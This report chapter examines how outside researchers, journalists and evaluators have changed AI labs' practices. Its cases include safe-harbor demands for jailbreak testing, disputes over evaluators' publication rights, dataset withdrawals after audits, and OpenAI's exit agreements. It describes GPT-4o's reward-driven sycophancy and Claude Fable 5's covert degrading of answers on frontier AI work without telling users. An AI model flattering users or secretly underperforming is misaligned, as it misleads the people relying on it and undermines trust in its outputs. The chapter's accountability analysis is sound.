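Companies had promised at the White House to reward outsiders for finding flaws, but their terms of service banned much of the testing that would find them. Longpre and 22 colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers and published their paper in March 2024 alongside an open letter. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), over 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter.

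OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited users from bypassing their models' safeguards or running similar tests. The rules were meant for malicious users, but a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help build a weapon also has to ask it. The company could then close the researcher's account without explanation, or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who investigated what he and a co-author called its "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions came without refunds and soon cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Its terms included the warning "we're going to come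 find You" for anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money.

Fear of losing access can influence research even when a company does nothing. In informal conversations, researchers described working on milder problems than the ones they thought important, sharing findings only with close contacts, and waiting to see what happened to those who went first. Some believed that OpenAI's access programme favoured people who knew its employees. These accounts came from the authors' own circle, so they cannot establish how common the problem was. They also exclude anyone the terms had deterred from testing at all.

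The letter asked companies for two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under US anti-hacking law or the section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical locks. It would also waive any terms of service that ban the research. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for their work. If it did so by mistake, it would offer an appeal and restore access.

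Researchers would accept duties in return. They would follow the company's disclosure policy, report flaws promptly and leave other people's data alone.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal protection depends on conduct, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it afterwards. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because the company has to decide whom to suspend while the testing is going on. They suggest letting universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance, with each organisation responsible for misuse of its API keys, or having an independent body review suspensions. They concede that vetting would help little if companies accepted only a few hand-picked partners. A company also cannot protect anyone from criminal law. In some places, generating certain images is illegal even for a test, and only a government can make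 an exception.

When the letter came out, the companies' policies varied considerably, according to the paper and its authors' launch post for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

| Company | Protection for uninvited testers, March 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test and attack its API, without an explicit legal promise |
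| Anthropic and Meta | Security research only, with the company as sole judge of good faith |
| Google | Security research only |
| Inflection and Midjourney | None |

According to the campaigners, OpenAI added the two kinds of model research after reading an early draft of the proposal. This is fairly strong evidence that the proposal influenced OpenAI, because the change closely matched the demand and came directly after OpenAI learned of it. The concession was partial, because the wording left unclear which activities OpenAI would protect.

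The public letter achieved less than the private draft. In February 2025, 11 months after the letter appeared, Stanford HAI reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that users still could not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for national security threats without breaking the rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues were still urging developers and policymakers to adopt safe harbors. OpenAI's 2024 amendment remains the only change of terms that can clearly be credited to the campaign.

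### Evaluators inside the labs

Brundage and colleagues focused mainly on testers whom companies let in. Miles Brundage, the lead author, previously ran policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an auditing organisation launched that January. They argue that public information will never be enough to judge a lab's safety, because many relevant details are legitimately secret, and that auditors therefore need access to the model's internals, the training process, internal records and staff.

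The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. The paper places the best current work at the first level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. It also reports that, at the time of writing, each lab negotiated its own contract for access, seldom published the terms, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

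For its first *Frontier Risk Report* in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and examine unpublished evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control over the rest.

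Demand for outside testing grew quickly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Anthropic also named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning Faculty's staff would work inside Anthropic. OpenAI said it planned to let outside groups test models during training.

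Critics had been asking for deeper access since at least January, but they were not the only influence. The break-in might have been enough by itself, and legal requirements were growing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice already required signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time, and that Illinois had passed a law in July requiring independent audits from 2028. A lab that admitted evaluators in September would have some practice by 2028.

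Labs could also still refuse access. The same month, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A company may have good reasons to cooperate with one evaluator and turn down another, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it just preferred the more lenient one.

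### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two people familiar with the talks. Both companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

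Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both labs wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, weeks after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. This exception is large because Anthropic is expanding its use of outside evaluators, and many of them will be new. It also seems to conflict with what Amodei said in September. It is unclear whether Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, works under these terms.

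OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large. Readers then know something is missing but cannot tell whether it mattered. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information labs treat as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. A training method, for instance, could be both a trade secret and the cause of a dangerous behaviour.

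Neither company denied wanting some control. They disputed how much and over whom, and outsiders can't check their claims without seeing the contracts. But according to one contract that Reuters saw, the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so at least some labs appear to have accepted terms that give evaluators more freedom.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

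On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and the company defended the dismissals the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

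OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company was not more specific about the reasons.

The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in over the Hugging Face break-in. He said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

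Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR while company policy restricted what he could tell it. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to settle the matter. OpenAI has not said which information it believes the researchers mishandled.

The effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. An evaluator needs employees who can explain which records matter and point out what a formal answer leaves out. Employees who think a badly judged message could cost them their jobs will probably say less. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been integral to the job until the week before. No independent evidence yet supports this impression, but it was easier to believe because OpenAI had faced an outcry in 2024 over exit agreements that discouraged former employees from criticising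 it. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

### Whether paid testers can still be critics

An embedded evaluator can find things that no outsider could. At four labs, METR saw unreleased models and internal company records, which Buolamwini and Gebru could not have seen through the public APIs they used. If a model is dangerous before its release, only someone the lab has let in can discover that in time.

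But the lab can also stop inviting an evaluator. Gender Shades embarrassed the companies somewhat, but they had no contract to cancel in response. An evaluator that depends on one or two labs for income and access, however, has to consider how each report will affect the next invitation. Even an honest evaluator might word a finding more gently or leave out a test that the lab disliked. Longpre and colleagues point to well-known conflicts of interest in other kinds of auditing where auditors are not independently selected.

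Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the company announced it would pay Accenture, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, the choice may be between evaluators paid by labs and no evaluators. Having paid evaluators is probably better, provided that readers know who paid and what the evaluator could not publish.

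Brundage and colleagues suggest more safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and lab jobs. Standard contracts would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions, and a separate body would audit the auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, AVERI and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the market they propose. The safeguards would also restrict them, though.

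Independence will not help much if the tests are poor, because an evaluator with complete freedom to publish can still miss a fault that it does not know how to test for. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from the access that labs have promised.

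In Bovens's terms, a tester given access can question the lab and form a judgement, but usually has no sanction except publicity. If the lab controls publication, the tester loses that sanction too and is closer to a consultant. METR could still criticise the companies in its risk report, because its terms let them withhold evidence but not change its conclusions. A tester would lose that freedom if the lab had to approve the whole report, a right Anthropic keeps over new firms. The Illinois law will remove some of the labs' control by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission audits of their compliance and publish summaries, though the developers will still hire the auditors.

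## Training datasets withdrawn after outside inspection

An evaluator needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, but anyone can download an open dataset and search it. The owner cannot suspend the critic's account, limit the questions or edit the findings. Readers can also check the critic's examples, because a downloaded copy stays the same. Amazon could answer the Gender Shades re-audit by saying it had since updated its software, but that reply is less useful to the publisher of an image dataset.

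Between 2019 and 2023, the owners of four well-known image datasets took all or part of them offline, in most cases soon after outsiders had inspected them. Only one of the four belonged to a company.

### ImageNet's labels for people

ImageNet, first presented in 2009, is a collection of about 14 million pictures that researchers use to teach software to recognise objects. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words developed at Princeton University. They searched the internet for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which described people. The full set had 2,832 categories of people, which drew little attention for a decade.

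The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described ImageNet's person categories in *Excavating AI*, an essay published on 19 September 2019. A picture of a child in sunglasses carried the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Other labels were racist or misogynistic slurs. Crawford and Paglen had also trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph of themselves and saw which label the model gave them.

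That month the ImageNet team announced that it would remove the pictures in 438 categories it considered offensive in any context and 1,155 that could offend in some contexts, The Art Newspaper (2019) reported. Pictures had started to disappear well before the project. Crawford and Paglen record that 1.2 million photographs of people became inaccessible in January 2019, eight months before their essay. The team said it had been working on fairness problems for a year, according to The Art Newspaper, but it had not told the people who used the data. One graduate student who asked for the pictures earlier in 2019 got no reply and assumed that the ageing website had a fault, Wired (2019) reported.

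The essay and the website therefore cannot have caused the January removal, though they may have prompted the team to explain it. Earlier criticism could still have played a part. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the team's own account of the work, mentions that people had reported abusive categories in WordNet and cites earlier outside studies of bias in ImageNet. Crawford and Paglen also thank Olga Russakovsky, who co-wrote the ImageNet paper, among those who had helped them or discussed the issues with them over the years. Neither document gives dates for those conversations.

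The maintainers did more than delete slurs. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories as potentially offensive. These held 600,040 pictures, just over half of those showing people. The team then checked whether each of the remaining 1,239 categories described something visible in a photograph. A philanthropist, for example, can't be identified by appearance. Only 158 passed, and Yang and colleagues recommended training on those alone.

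The removal addressed only part of the criticism. Crawford and Paglen objected to collecting people's holiday photographs without their knowledge and to sorting people into types at all. Yang and colleagues treated the privacy of the people pictured as outside the scope of their paper. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step but doubted that it would resolve the deeper problems.

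### 80 Million Tiny Images

The ImageNet announcement did not lead the owners of a similar collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, to check it before outside researchers did. Researchers at MIT and New York University had introduced the collection in 2006. Like ImageNet, it used nouns from WordNet to gather pictures from search engines. Vinay Prabhu, of the start-up UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, examined it for *Large image datasets* (2020). According to VentureBeat, it contained nearly 2,000 pictures labelled with a racial slur, labels such as "child molester", and photographs taken up women's skirts.

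The study appeared in June 2020, and the collection was offline by 1 July. Antonio Torralba, one of its creators, told The Register that this was "so that the offending images and categories can be removed". In their official statement, quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators instead announced a permanent withdrawal. The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so a person often could not tell what they showed, and manual inspection could not guarantee finding every offensive one. At 50 images a minute, the average rate that Crawford and Paglen give for ImageNet's labelling, checking all 79.3 million pictures would also have taken about 26,000 hours.

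There is good evidence that the study caused the withdrawal. The collection had been available for about 14 years, its creators acted within weeks, and their statement acknowledged that someone had brought the problem to their attention. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, called the decision a direct result of the study. Lero had an interest in saying so, but a separate case study in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) also credits the investigation. The protests that followed George Floyd's death may have led MIT to act faster on a complaint about racist labels.

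Prabhu and Birhane had urged MIT only to delete the offensive categories, as ImageNet had done, and argued that large datasets should stay open so that outsiders could audit them. But withdrawing a free, ageing research collection was much less work for MIT than repairing it.

### Microsoft's ten million faces

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 as a training set for face recognition, with about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people. Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, reports in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* that the "celebrities" included 798 journalists, several critics of surveillance and a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Harvey also used research papers that cited the dataset to identify its users, who included IBM, Hitachi, the Chinese companies Megvii and SenseTime, and researchers affiliated with China's military university.

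On 10 April 2019, the *Financial Times* published an article based on this research. Microsoft took the dataset down within days without an announcement. The newspaper reported the deletion in June, in a story that The Irish Times also ran, as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. Other accounts date the removal to May or June, but Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, also reports that Microsoft promoted the dataset only until April.

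Microsoft said it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over" and that the employee who ran it had left. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) point out in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that the end of a competition is an odd reason to delete the data, and they treat the removal as a response to the criticism. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suggested that Microsoft's lawyers had worried about European data protection law, which restricts the processing of biometric data. Microsoft said it knew of no such problem. The law had applied for almost a year by then, so it explains the timing only if the newspaper's questions drew the lawyers' attention to the dataset.

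After the same reporting, Duke took down DukeMTMC, footage of people on its campus from eight surveillance cameras. Stanford removed a dataset of pictures taken by a webcam in a San Francisco café, at the request of one of the researchers who had used them. Three unrelated owners removed datasets within about two months of one investigation, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

It is less clear that Microsoft changed its practice. Harvey found that Microsoft researchers published a paper in November 2019 that used MS-Celeb-1M to train a system for analysing facial movements, and that the paper's project page offered a smaller version of the dataset for download.

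### LAION-5B and the links to abuse images

LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION, is a list of more than five billion web links to images, with captions. LAION does not distribute the images, so developers download them using the links. Stability AI helped fund the dataset, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

Warnings about illegal content came early. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer told a researcher in a public chat that the team had tried to filter out child sexual abuse material but could not guarantee success, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it. AI researcher Alex Champandard found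 another suspicious caption and tipped off David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who began investigating in September 2023.

Thiel's team could not simply look at the pictures, because viewing such material is a crime in the United States even for researchers. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used a procedure that avoided it:

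1. The team selected links that LAION's own software had rated as unsafe.
2. It sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a numerical fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Small changes to a picture do not prevent a match.
3. It passed matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view and verify them.
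4. It searched the dataset for entries that closely resembled the confirmed images, which turned up further pictures of the same victims.

The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The validated images account for about one link in 5.8 million, but the report described its count as a significant underestimate. Many links no longer worked, the lists of known images were incomplete, and the software that rated pictures as unsafe missed some.

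LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and, after speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, said that European law required immediate deletion of the illegal data. The report clearly caused the withdrawal, since LAION said so, but the law left LAION little choice once it knew about the illegal data. LAION also took down its smaller LAION-400M, which Birhane and her co-authors had audited two years earlier in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a study of misogyny and pornography in such datasets. They had not asked for a withdrawal and had encouraged LAION to keep the data accessible to researchers.

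LAION complained that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reported instead that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the report. Either way, LAION had far less time than the 52 days that IBM, Microsoft and Face++ got before the press named them in coverage of the Gender Shades audit. Thiel's team did report the links to child-protection organisations, which could get the pictures removed at their source.

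The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, just over eight months after the withdrawal. LAION (2024) compared fingerprints of the pictures, which came from a 2023 study of data tampering, with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection groups, so it didn't have to open any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. The matches for each source add up to 2,861, more than the number of links removed, presumably because some links were on more than one list.

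If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious, which hides the illegal ones among them.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead. But the lists contain only images that child-protection groups already know about, so the total including unknown images could be higher. By then, Thiel no longer thought that cleaning the datasets was the right aim. He told 404 Media that they "kind of just need to be scratched" and that websites should stop hosting them.

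### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Peng and colleagues studied what happened to MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after their owners withdrew them. They collected papers that cited either dataset or anything derived from it, and read a sample of about one in five to see whether each had used the data. They also searched for surviving copies.

| What they found | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | On two public sites | None found |
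| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the sample gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020 alone. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could not trace every derived dataset. In a related post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal, many of them at leading conferences. The withdrawals did not stop research with the datasets, though some of this work must have begun before them. It is unclear whether the withdrawals reduced use, because nobody knows how much there would have been without them.

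Copies of MS-Celeb-1M spread quickly. In June 2019, Harvey found the files on a file-sharing network, where people in at least nine countries had downloaded them 44 times by 10 June. That October, a computer-vision conference held a contest using a version of the dataset, with prizes from Huawei and another Chinese company. Even researchers worried about discrimination reused the faces. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists two fairness datasets built from MS-Celeb-1M, including Racial Faces in the Wild.

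Deleting the MS-Celeb-1M website also removed the official copy of Microsoft's licence, which had allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution. Of 21 repositories that offered models trained on the dataset, 18 had released them under licences that allow commercial use. Peng and colleagues also think it mattered that neither Microsoft nor Duke clearly told researchers to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images did ask everyone to delete their copies, but the study did not cover that dataset, so it cannot show whether asking works better.

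Peng and colleagues want dataset creators, users, conference committees and other researchers to share responsibility for preventing harm. The committees are best placed to impose a penalty because they decide which papers to accept, and a rejection is harder for researchers to ignore than the closure of a dataset's website. Committees could require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn and to justify using it.

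LAION has one advantage over Microsoft because its dataset contains links. When a website deletes an abuse image, the link stops working in every copy of the dataset. This does not remove images that developers have already downloaded. LAION can only ask those developers to compare their collections with the cleaned dataset and delete any images it no longer links to.

Trained models are even harder to recall than datasets. Stanford's report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time LAION released its cleaned dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal came about eight months after the recommendation and did not affect copies that people already had.

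Like the withdrawal of a dataset, the retraction of a paper can fail to reach people who already have a copy. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, an open corpus of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It found about 12,229, and for 79% of them nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

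### Better checks or less disclosure

Some critics of the datasets also opposed withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* called closing datasets after audits "often a step backwards" because it leaves the underlying problems unaddressed. Crawford and Paglen pointed out that models trained on the data stay in use after it is removed, and that researchers can then no longer trace a model's faults to their source.

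Companies could also respond to such exposure by keeping their data private. Stanford scanned only LAION's data for its report (Fortune, 2023), so other public collections may contain abuse images too. A company that collects pictures from the same websites but doesn't release them runs little risk of such a study. Marcus Rogers, who researches digital forensics at Purdue University, told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know" what their data contains.

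Secrecy about training data predates the LAION scandal. *Multimodal datasets* complained in 2021 that institutions kept collections of this size hidden. Developers scored low on disclosing training data in the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, two months before Stanford's report, and their scores were still low in 2025. The exposures may have given developers another reason for secrecy, besides competition and copyright lawsuits, but probably not the main one. They did not deter LAION, which has continued to release large open datasets of video and audio.

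The evidence that these cases led commercial labs to check their data better is weak. Stability AI said it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, and Google said it had used LAION-400M only for its first Imagen model, which it never released. Google's researchers had inspected that dataset and found pornography and racist slurs. Both companies took these steps before Stanford's report, so the report cannot have caused them. LAION's own change is easier to establish because LAION published its method and counts. It now urges other developers to use the same lists of known images.

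Outsiders cannot tell how many have done so. European law now requires summaries of training data, which may name the main sources, but nobody can match a summary against a list of fingerprints. Outsiders would need the data itself, or a court that can order a company to produce it, as in the copyright suit that led Anthropic to agree to destroy its pirated books.

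## Decisions reversed within days of exposure

Outsiders have sometimes changed what a lab does without a copy of the data or a court order. Three times between May 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic reversed a decision within about a week of it becoming public. By comparison, IBM, the fastest company to respond to the Gender Shades audit, took 66 days. In all three cases, though, the lab gave up only part of the practice.

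### OpenAI's exit agreements

Start-up employees often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, a stake in the company that may one day be worth millions of dollars. Equity "vests" once the employee has earned it, and companies do not normally take it back. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and a leading safety researcher, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Days later, on 17 May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise lasted for life, and a former employee would break it just by admitting that it existed, according to the extracts in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who did not sign fairly quickly risked losing equity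 they had already earned, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He also said that OpenAI had been rewriting its exit papers for about a month, and invited worried former staff to contact him.

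The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. In April 2023 he had signed incorporation papers that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity very broad power over former employees' holdings. A letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. He may have signed the papers without noticing that provision, but several senior executives had put their names to the arrangement, so it was more than a template clause that nobody had noticed.

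By 24 May, a week after the first report, OpenAI was writing to former employees to release them from the non-disparagement clauses they had signed, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. It promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

If OpenAI was already rewriting its exit paperwork in April, outside criticism cannot have started that work. But new paperwork would have helped only people who had not yet left. Altman at first told those who had already signed that they could contact him, and OpenAI issued a general release only after Vox had published the documents. The reporting therefore probably caused the release, which was the more valuable part of the concession.

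OpenAI kept its rules on confidential information. It also kept some power over when former staff could sell their shares, until it said in June that it would treat them like current employees. That month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for the freedom to warn the public about risks when internal channels had failed, even if this revealed some confidential information. The changes to OpenAI's exit papers did not go that far, and in October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, citing confidentiality.

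Anthropic changed its agreements too. At the end of June 2024, a post on LessWrong, a public forum popular with AI safety researchers, claimed that Anthropic had bound former staff to secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied there in early July that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

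The only evidence for the date of 1 June is McCandlish's own statement. If the date is right, the forum post did not start the change. OpenAI's embarrassment is a more likely cause, since Anthropic began a little over a week after OpenAI released its former staff. This would be an example of the anticipation that Bovens describes. The forum post did get Anthropic to explain its policy in public, which mattered because former staff needed to know about their new freedom in order to use it.

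### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also reinforced their doubts and anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The fault arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had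 kept flattery in check.

OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the new version and reading their feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It relied on the test results and user feedback, and later wrote that this had been "the wrong call". Its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy.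 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed this out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. He found it worrying that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it had published.

OpenAI's own monitoring also contributed to the rollback, but public complaints probably mattered a good deal, because the company's usual measures of user opinion had favored the update. If people rate flattering answers highly, more ratings will not reveal the problem, so someone has to describe it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up.

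Criticism also led OpenAI to give a better explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" and noted that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. On 2 May OpenAI published the longer account, with the details about reward signals and testers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) welcomed it and compared it to the report a good engineering team writes after an outage.

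In that account OpenAI announced several changes to how it launches models:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- It would give more weight to the impressions of people who try a model by hand.
- It would sometimes let volunteers test a model before general release.
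- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on their reactions. It also kept the final decision on every launch.

Some evidence suggests that the changes lasted at least until August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and published results from a sycophancy test. The share of sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6%. A week later, after users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI announced a small update to make its manner warmer and said that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore built the test, used it on a minor change and told users about that change, as it had promised. But outsiders had only the company's word for the results, and neither release showed whether a bad result would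 stop a launch. The promise to stop a launch was the most important one and the hardest to check, because the public may never learn about a model that OpenAI holds back.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who had grown attached to the older model protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A company that responds quickly to its users will sometimes have to choose between those who find a model too flattering and those who miss its warmth.

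### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking skills were so strong that Anthropic let only a few trusted partners use it without Fable's extra safeguards. In Fable, filters called classifiers checked each request. When a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, written for Interconnects by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which listed these areas and said users would always be told when the older model replied.

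Anthropic described a fourth restriction on page 13 of a 319-page system card, but not in the announcement. It covered work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but less well, and the user would not know. Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage listed three possible methods for weakening the answers: altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

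Anthropic cited safety, saying it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about developers willing to ignore those terms.

Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included both open-model researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the view that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities in one company would slow science.

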